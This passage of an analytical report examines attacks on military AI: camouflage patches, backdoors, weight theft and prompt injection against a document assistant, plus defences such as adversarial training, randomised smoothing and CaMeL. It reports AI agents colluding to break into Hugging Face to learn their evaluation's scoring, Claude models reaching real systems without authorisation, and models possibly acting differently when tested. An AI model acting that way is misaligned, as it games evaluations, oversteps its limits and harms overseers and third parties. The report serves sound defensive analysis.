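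The Army has asked industry for a full record of every action, adjustable thresholds for how confident the system must be before it responds, a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and an "undo" function. Undoing an action would let someone reconnect a headquarters that an agent had wrongly disconnected, but it could not reverse a leak once the enemy had read the document. The Army wants agents because they act faster than people, but that speed also makes it harder for someone to notice a problem in time to use the kill switch.

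The pilot is small so far, but the Army has larger ambitions. It chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions for work worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). A separate task force at Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, with roles such as network analyst, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

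### The model as an insider

Security services have long worried about insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access. An agent can become an insider threat if an outsider takes control of it through an injection, or if someone planted a backdoor during its training. It can also do damage without any enemy involved if training left the model misaligned. In a mild example from the Australian-led guidance, an agent told to keep a computer running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require a restart.

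In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, and some took part even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

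More than one company has had this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found no other cases of similar severity in a search of roughly 481 million records. These were tests of hacking ability, run without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would misbehave. But they show that an agent can do real damage outside the limits its operators thought they had set. Sok called the Hugging Face break-in a "reality check" for the Army and pointed out that nobody had intended it, whereas an adversary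 would intend harm.

Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that the largest risk lies in data, people and discipline rather than in the model acting as an insider. He cites research that people often disclose more to conversational software than to other people or in questionnaires, and he expects some of GenAI.mil's many users to grow careless as the tool becomes routine. He is probably right about assistants that can only answer questions, but his argument weakens as models gain tools, because their mistakes then have direct effects. Careless users also make prompt injections easier, since somebody has to let the planted file in.

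Comparing a model to a human insider helps with some decisions, such as how much access to grant, but the two differ in important ways. Disloyal clerks are rare, and their colleagues may notice them. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy has a dangerous tendency, thousands of others have it too, possibly including the copies that an organisation uses to check the first one's work. The threat of prison does not deter a model, and there is no bank account or foreign contact for investigators to look into. Vetting therefore has to rely on tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

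Anthropic has made one of the most detailed attempts at such vetting. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment and rated it low. The previous rating was "very low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR then reviewed that part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also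 thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but METR states that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

A defence ministry can take only limited reassurance from this. The rating covers only Anthropic's models, which GenAI.mil does not offer. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, each more capable successor needs a new assessment, including the advanced models that US officials plan to put on secret networks.

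## How likely are these attacks in military use?

Researchers have carried out most published attacks on ML in laboratories, where they have the model's weights, choose the images and can try again as often as they like. An enemy in the field usually has only partial knowledge of the model and limited access to its data or inputs. A pattern meant to fool a drone also has to work at different distances and angles and in different weather.

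| Attack | What the enemy must know | What the enemy must reach | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern computed to hide a vehicle | The weights, or a close substitute | Its own vehicle | Distance, angle, light, a second kind of sensor |
| Decoys and ordinary camouflage | Very little | Its own ground | A closer look, a second kind of sensor |
| Backdoor | Roughly how the developers train the model | The training data, and later the scene | Further training on clean data |
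| Theft of the weights | Where the file is | A crashed drone or a network | Encryption, ordinary network security |
| Prompt injection | Very little | A file the assistant will read | Model training, narrow permissions |

### RAND's case for a lower risk

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) considered how these requirements apply in military use. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from a US system that combines cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

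Keeping the model secret gave little protection in a test on small pictures of everyday objects. The group's model was right 73% of the time. An attack that used its exact weights cut this to 8%, and an attacker who knew neither the weights, the design nor the training data still cut it to 18%. However, these attackers could change every pixel directly. To do that against a real drone, an enemy would have to break into the network that carries the video, and could then do more serious harm than making the model mislabel a truck.

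The group then took a Jeep into the high desert and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patterns, or patches, attached. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three target detection models. In a digital test, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, they sometimes caused detection errors, such as marking it as two objects, but this stopped above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields to fool aircraft at realistic distances, which would be practical only for targets that seldom move.

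The football-field estimate partly depends on the lens. A patch of width *s* at distance *d* covers about

$$n = \frac{f s}{d}$$

pixels, where *f* is the magnification of the lens, measured in pixels. With a wide lens (*f* = 1,700), a patch 1.2 metres wide covers 68 pixels from 30 metres and less than one from 3,000 metres. A lens a hundred times stronger brings it back to 68. The vehicle grows and shrinks in the same proportion, so a camera that can show a launcher in detail can also show a pattern on its roof. Distance protects the drone best if its model can recognise vehicles from very few pixels, and Zhang and colleagues do recommend models that work at the smallest possible scale.

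They also argued that video makes hiding harder. At 30 frames a second, a patch that works 99% of the time still fails about once every 3.3 seconds (30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second), which is often enough to track a vehicle. This assumes that failures in different frames are independent. But successive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

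In the other experiments, an enemy had little reason to use sophisticated attacks. When the group simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, the model's detection score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. For intercepted speech, the group tested a model that identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. An advanced attack reduced this to 70%, but plain static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the advanced attack was designed to disrupt transcription, not speaker identification.

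Combining sensors makes attacks even harder, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar. But several sensors can fail together. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had cameras, radar and laser sensors, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her previous movements each time.

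RAND's reassurance is convincing for the case it studied, a moving vehicle with a printed pattern on it. The study did not cover decoys or attacks through a computer network, and an enemy might well find both easier.

### Later and conflicting tests from the air

Several of the same researchers were blunter in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They called their printed patches "entirely ineffective" in the desert and suggested that the real-world threat may be overstated.

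An Australian group had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and photographed the cars from above. A car detector's confidence that an object was present fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 for one car and 0.396 for another. Strips laid on the ground around a third car cut its score from 0.914 to 0.288. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed all three cars.

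The two results conflict less than they appear to because the test conditions differed. Du's group tuned each patch on hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from a fixed height of 40 or 60 metres. RAND's Jeep drove through varied terrain while the drone changed height. Both groups knew the detector's weights. Patches therefore seem most useful to an enemy who knows both the model and the viewpoint, such as that of a satellite passing regularly over a fixed site. Even there, clouds and shadows may interfere.

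Simulation still does not reliably predict which attacks will work best in the real world. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that strips around a car worked best in simulation, where they cut the detector's score by 86% on average. When printed, patches on the roof worked better than the strips, cutting the score by 66% to 80%. Adding simulated weather while designing the patches did not reliably help. An enemy who tests only in simulation could therefore choose the wrong design, even with the detector's exact weights.

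Attackers also have to avoid human notice, since a garish pattern may hide a soldier from the software but attract an analyst's attention. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing designed to fool both people and drone-mounted detectors, and reports large falls in detection rates on several models. If such clothing works outside the paper's own tests, it would weaken one of the better arguments for keeping an analyst in the loop.

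The US military has funded research on this problem for years through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme that sought defences against broad families of attacks and produced public tools for testing defences. A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), began in 2025 to address the more basic question of how well the attacks work in operations. DARPA says most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, so the results may not carry over to the battlefield.

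SABER covers models that recognise or classify things and excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It also counts tampering with the computers that run a model as a valid attack. This is sensible, because an enemy benefits whether a drone fails because of paint designed to fool its model or because of altered software.

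### Decoys and tyres in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced more evidence about simple deception than about patterns computed to fool a model. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had filmed the decoys and sent their positions to ships. Decoys that fool people will probably also fool a model, because it learned what a launcher looks like from pictures that people had labelled.

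In 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later cited this as a simple change that makes it hard for computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Russia's purpose is less certain, as a NATO official had thought the tyres were there to protect the bombers from drones. Even if unintended, the tyres would be a good attack. They require no calculation or access to the model's weights, and they work because few training photographs show a bomber covered in tyres.

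Retraining on such photographs would help until the enemy tried nets, planks or paint. Older forms of camouflage led to the same contest, but a model can repeat the same mistake on every aircraft until somebody notices. Reports from the front seldom show whether a person or a model made a mistake, so nobody outside the armed forces can calculate a reliable success rate for these attacks.

### What organisations have reported

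Surveys of ordinary organisations give some idea of how often attacks happen, though not in war. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners in 2022. Some reported real attacks, but the researchers found nothing about an organisation that predicted whether it would be attacked. In a 2020 study, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the tools to secure their ML systems. Such organisations may also fail to notice attacks, so a low number of reports is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

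*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that attackers who already have access to a network will often find it more practical to attack the software, data or hardware around a model than to compute adversarial inputs. Recent incidents fit this view. Models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during security tests in the summer. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

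### Do states hide their best attacks?

A sceptic could reply that the public record omits the attacks that matter, because an intelligence service with a reliable way to blind a surveillance drone would not publish it. RAND's own findings partly support this. Once defenders discover a particular pattern, they can usually train the model to resist it, so the enemy has good reason to save it for an important moment. An attack that hides something is also designed to go unnoticed. A ministry can therefore infer little about the opening days of a war from the fact that few incidents are known in peacetime.

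However, secret attacks face the same physical limits as published ones. No intelligence service can make a camera record a pattern too small for it to resolve. An attack held back for years may also fail, since the enemy can't test it on the real system without risking discovery, and the defender may replace the model in the meantime. The sceptic's argument justifies a wide margin of error, especially for backdoors, which depend less on fine visual detail than computed patterns do, but not the assumption that every laboratory attack has a working secret counterpart.

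### Cheaper break-ins

The more serious reply to the reassuring view is that AI has made ordinary hacking easier. An enemy who breaks into a network may be able to copy the drone's weights, alter its training data or read the assistant's library. The National Academies' study of US Air Force testing, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), called strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. If cyber defence weakens, attacks that RAND considered impractical for lack of access become more practical.

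The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence of this on December 1, 2026. Its test network, Zero Energy, simulates a company with good security and has no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

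Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five, but at $168 an attempt, an attacker could afford to try again.

AISI made the test easier than a real attack in some important ways. It switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, put no active defenders on the network and, through a setup error, gave the models more starting access than intended. A classified military network would also have fewer outside connections. Even so, progress has been very fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Claude Mythos Preview was the first, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

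Enemies may be unable to use OpenAI's models without safeguards, but they can download other models. On the April network, downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If that lag holds for harder networks, almost any intelligence service could obtain models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

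Real attacks have started to increase too. In September, British officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the large number of newly discovered software flaws. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that their tools were easy to detect, and that basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is less reassuring for a ministry with old equipment and hundreds of suppliers than for a well-run network.

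### Priorities for the drone and the assistant

Ordinary camouflage and decoys are the most likely attacks on the drone, because they are cheap and have already worked in war. Theft of the weights deserves almost as much attention, since it lets the enemy test attacks in advance. A backdoor planted through a supplier is probably much rarer, but it could hide every launcher at once. Computed patterns matter most at fixed sites and least for moving convoys.

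Prompt injection is the most pressing ML-specific danger for the document assistant, because distance and bad weather don't weaken a planted sentence. An ordinary break-in is at least as serious, since it could expose the whole library without involving the model. Isolating the network makes a break-in harder but does little against an injection in a file that staff bring in from outside.

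## Which measures reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Defenders can make the model harder to fool, protect the data and software around it, or design the wider system so that a fooled model does less damage. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy, more computing, more staff time or a less useful system.

### Training on attacked pictures

The most widely studied way to harden an image model is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. They look for weights θ that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has changed each picture in the worst permitted way:

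$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search for a harmful change δ, and 𝔼 is the average over the training pictures. For each batch, the computer uses projected gradient descent to find harmful changes, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures. It computes the changes for the next batch against the new weights.

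Each step of the attack takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so taking ten attack steps before each adjustment of the weights makes training take about 11 times as much. Robust models also seem to need far more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a model trained on 500 million samples to recognise the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with only 50,000 for training. The model classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones.

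Models have become more accurate under attack, but the improvement has taken a lot of computing. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years. They also found that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

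The loss of accuracy is easy to miss, because researchers usually compare robust models with one another and not with ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard with ordinary models. On ImageNet, a collection of pictures in a thousand classes, the most robust model classifies 78.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 91% correctly. The robust model's accuracy falls to 62.1% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 1.6% of the brightness range. Part of the gap between the two models arises because the best ordinary models use different designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same design, the average loss on ImageNet was 8.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere.

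Whether a robust model is worth this loss depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose that the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall if the enemy alters more than a share *q* of the pictures, where

$$q = \frac{0.910 - 0.788}{(0.910 - 0.788) + 0.621} \approx 0.16$$

The drone's owners care mostly about launchers, but few frames show one, so an average over every frame would favour the ordinary model. If half the launchers carry a deceptive pattern, the robust model would recognise about 70% of all launchers and the ordinary one about 46%. These figures come from everyday photographs and small pixel changes, so they illustrate the choice but don't predict how well the drone would perform.

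Adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of attack that developers include in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy under the worst attack for each model was below random guessing. The drone's developers would therefore have to train on simulated patches, netting and reflectors as well as faint pixel changes, and add each new attack the enemy tries.

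### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing offers something adversarial training does not, a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common label. A small deliberate change to the picture makes little difference to the vote, because the added noise is much larger than the change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand:

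$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here σ is the noise strength, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *R* is the certified radius. No change smaller than *R* can alter the winning label, including changes made by future attacks.

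If σ = 0.5 and the model labels 90% of the copies "launcher" and 10% "farm lorry", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the radius is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

To compare a change with this radius, one squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. In a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, an attacker who alters every pixel equally can change each by only 0.0064 before reaching the radius of 0.64. If a painted panel covers 400 pixels and changes each by 0.5, the size of the change is 0.5 × √400 = 10, more than 15 times the certified radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover the painted launcher. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a model that already mistakes the launcher for a lorry may be certified to keep making that mistake.

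Stronger noise does not necessarily fix this, because it can make the image hard to recognise, which keeps certified radii small (Goli and Farnia, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, 2024). If the developers double σ to 1.0 and the vote narrows to 70% against 30%, the radius falls to about 0.52. Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct label for changes of up to 0.5 on only 49% of ImageNet pictures. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have worked on guarantees for other kinds of change, but a guarantee for paint would have to cover very large changes in a small area.

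The method also needs a lot of computing power while the drone is flying. If the software makes 1,000 noisy copies of each frame and the camera records 30 frames a second, the onboard computer must run the model 30,000 times a second.

### Records, signatures and access limits

A hardened model can still learn a backdoor from a dishonest employee at the labelling company. Provenance records, which list who took, labelled and later changed each training picture, help to find that employee's work. Digital signatures make the records hard to forge. Software calculates a fingerprint of each file, which changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, and signs it with a secret key. The ministry can later recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature with the matching public key. It can check the model's weights in the same way before loading them onto a drone.

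Signing takes almost no computing. The main burden is administrative, since someone has to guard the keys, keep the records and decide what to do with old pictures that have no recorded history. There may be nobody who could sign text from the public web. A ministry can realistically keep such records for the assistant's library and for its own fine-tuning data, but not for everything a commercial language model was trained on.

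A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since somebody signed it. The dishonest employee's pictures of launchers with orange squares would pass this check because the tampering happened before signing. The records become useful once someone catches the employee. If they show that this person labelled 4,000 of the two million pictures, the developers can remove those and retrain the model. Without the records, they would have to distrust the whole collection.

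To protect the weights, the drone's makers can encrypt the file and keep the key in a chip that erases it when someone opens the case. This works well if someone finds a wreck, but less well if an enemy captures a drone that is still running, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Keeping the best model on the ground avoids the problem, but the drone must then send all its video over a radio link that the enemy can jam.

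Limits on queries slow attackers who probe a model or copy it through its answers. Since recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, a limit of 50 a day per account could stretch an attack to 20 days and give security staff time to notice it. An attacker with 20 stolen accounts could still finish in a day, and a busy staff officer may have good reason to send more than 50. Hiding confidence scores also gives attackers less information, but analysts use those scores to decide which frames to examine first.

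### Proofs about the surrounding code

The code around a model is ordinary software, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that it will never fail in certain ways. This is called formal verification, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input it describes, while testers can try billions of inputs and still miss the one that lets an attacker in.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 test programs that use these libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details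 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program will finish without a crash or memory error on any specified input under 64 megabytes, in a simulated environment with Linux and a RISC-V processor.

This matters for both examples because the drone's software decodes images and the assistant's extracts text from contractors' documents, and an enemy may have made any of those files. A memory error in either program could let a malicious file take over the computer without the attacker needing to fool the model. Verified decoders would prevent this kind of attack, at least on the kind of processor the proof assumes.

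Attackers can still look for the parts that nobody has verified. Cryspen, which develops verified cryptographic software, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade of projects, large verified components stayed free of bugs but the unverified code connecting them did not. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) add in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only a model of the program and the properties someone chose to state. This also means no proof can establish that the drone's labels are correct, because nobody can define a launcher in terms of pixels as exactly as engineers can define a memory error.

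### Backups for the drone

A second type of sensor can find a vehicle that the camera's model has missed. Suppose the camera and a radar each miss 10% of launchers and each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless vehicles, and their errors are independent. If the drone reports a vehicle when either sensor detects it, the system misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of launchers. If an enemy pattern makes the camera's model miss 80% of launchers, the system misses only 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%.

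Raising an alarm when either sensor detects a launcher increases the false alarm rate from 5% to almost 10%. Requiring both sensors to agree would cut it to 0.25% and help against cheap decoys, but the system would then miss 19% of launchers in normal conditions and 82% when the enemy uses the pattern. A single rule can't protect equally well against hidden launchers and fake ones. A radar also adds weight and uses power, so the drone can't stay in the air as long.

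Another option is to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system has been shown to work acceptably. The drone's owners might allow the model to run only in daylight, over farmland and within a tested range of heights, and have the software switch it off in other conditions. This would avoid many errors without extra computing. However, the owners would lose the model's help for much of the day, and an enemy who works out the limits can move its launchers at night.

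The owners then need something to fall back on. For the drone, this could be a group of analysts who watch the most important sites themselves, helped by a simple program that marks anything moving. For the assistant, it could be a keyword search. A fallback will be slower than the system it replaces. It also only works if people keep practising with it, so the organisation has to pay to maintain skills it may never need.

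### Least privilege and untrusted text

The document assistant leaked the brigade's dates because it could read a stranger's text, read secrets and send messages in the same task. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the leak. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access that its current task requires. To answer an officer's question about cranes, the assistant needs to search port surveys, but it doesn't need access to the movement orders or the mail system.

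Permissions this narrow are hard to set in advance, because officers ask about many things. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind and other researchers published in 2025, sets them separately for each request. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. Conventional software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before every use of a tool.

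For the question about cranes, the privileged model might write a plan to find the port surveys, extract each crane's lifting capacity and list those above 60 tonnes. The quarantined model then reads the survey with the hidden sentence. The sentence may well corrupt this model's output, but the model can only return a value for the capacity, and the plan contains no step that searches movement orders or sends mail. If the officer had asked for an email, the software would still mark any address taken from the survey as untrusted, and a rule could block sending to that address.

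CaMeL can still give false answers. If the enemy writes in the survey that a weak crane can lift 80 tonnes, CaMeL will pass on that figure. It also works poorly for requests whose steps depend on what a document says, such as "do whatever this form requires", because the privileged model has to plan without reading the form. Somebody also has to write the security rules. If the rules are too strict, the assistant keeps stopping to ask for permission, and officers may start to approve every request without reading it.

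CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less than other defences do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, with task performance comparable to an undefended system. A filter that scans documents for injections can reduce task completion far more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 61% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with no defence and 32% with such a filter. The same paper reports that the test set is flawed because some planted text overwrites information the model needs, which made some failures unavoidable.

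Marking outside text as data, a technique called spotlighting, slightly raised task completion under attack, to 66%. But it may do little for security. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded 43% of the time on one group of software tasks without a defence and 45% with spotlighting. The strictest filter cut the attack success rate to 6%, but the model then completed only 5% of the same tasks in normal use, down from 65%, so an office would soon switch the filter off.

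Several other designs share CaMeL's general approach of putting the important decisions in conventional software, which does not follow instructions it finds in a document. Among the designs *CARI* (2026) lists, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to information as it moves through an agent, Progent lets developers program an agent's privileges, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions separately.

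### People as a check

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will check its outputs, which helps only if that person is willing to disagree with them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, unjustified distrust.

Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, made worse by a practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

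The largest experiment on the problem in a military setting is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A brief introductory course could therefore make staff trust AI more without improving their judgement, although these figures include all changes of answer, not only mistaken ones.

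Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and to 702 civilians of similar age and education. They compared the two groups on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's shape against a guide. After wrong AI advice, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was described as thoroughly tested, while this description made little difference to the civilians.

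The study suggests that military education helps, but it can't show that education caused the difference between cadets and civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the civilians took the test three years before the cadets did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may overstate distrust, because it seems to count people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The study analysed 516, so it can have excluded almost none because the cadet and the AI already agreed. For the same reason, the figures for wrong advice probably understate how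 often people gave up a correct answer.

The experiment also had no equivalent of the drone's worst error, which is failing to mark a launcher. Participants always had an aircraft to look at, whereas an analyst may never see an unmarked launcher. More accurate models could make this problem worse, since earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more such errors when automation is consistently very accurate.

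Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend countering the problem through training, design and procedures. A useful procedure for the drone would be to have analysts watch a random sample of unmarked video. If they watch 2% of it and the enemy has hidden 20 launchers, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%. With 60 hidden launchers, the chance is 70%. Finding one can reveal the pattern that hid the rest.

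Careful checking takes a lot of people. If the model marks 2,000 frames an hour and an analyst needs two minutes to judge each one independently, the unit needs 67 analysts on duty at all times. Ten analysts would have only 18 seconds per frame, and would tend to accept the model's marks without really checking them.

### Whether to limit the harm or prevent the error

Halving the chance that an attack works reduces the risk as much as halving the harm it does, but limits on what a model can do are harder for an enemy to get around than hardening. An enemy can keep looking for a pattern or a sentence that gets past a hardened model, and past experience suggests that it will find one. If the assistant has no connection to the mail system, though, the enemy can't make it send mail. Limits also work against threats that the designers did not foresee, including a backdoor or a misaligned model.

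The drone is the strongest case against relying on limits to a model's permissions, because the harm is a missed launcher and removing permissions can't prevent that. A second sensor gives another chance to detect the launcher, but an enemy can attack that sensor too. Some military systems don't have time for a second check. For example, if a model has to identify an incoming missile within seconds, its own resistance to deception may be most of the protection available.

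Limits on a model also tend to weaken with use, because staff find narrow access inconvenient and ask for exceptions that each look reasonable. The limits depend on conventional software, which AI has made easier to break into. Even a well-contained model has to be fairly hard to fool, because one that is fooled every day will exhaust the analysts who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

For the document assistant, limiting the harm still achieves more than filters and special training, which leave gaps that a patient enemy can find. Narrow permissions and a design like CaMeL prevent most leaks at a tolerable cost. For the drone, the choice between the two approaches is closer. A second sensor and random checks of unmarked video probably deserve funding first, because they work against paint, netting and backdoors. Adversarial training is worth adding if the enemy is likely to disguise a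 large share of its launchers and the owners can accept some loss of accuracy on undisguised ones.

| Measure | Surveillance drone | Document assistant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helps against the patterns developers train on | Similar training stops many simple injections | Accuracy and computing |
| Randomised smoothing | Covers faint pixel changes, not paint | Little use | Many runs of the model per picture |
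| Provenance and signatures | Trace a dishonest labeller's pictures | Show who added or changed a document | Record-keeping |
| Limits on weights and queries | Make it harder to test camouflage on the real model | Slow down an attacker with a stolen account | Inconvenience, less information for users |
| Formal verification | Protects the image decoder | Protects the software that opens files | Writing exact specifications |
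| Second type of sensor | Finds many vehicles that the camera misses | Not applicable | Weight, power and false alarms |
| Narrower operational design domain | Daylight and tested terrain only | Approved libraries and types of question only | Hours or tasks without the model |
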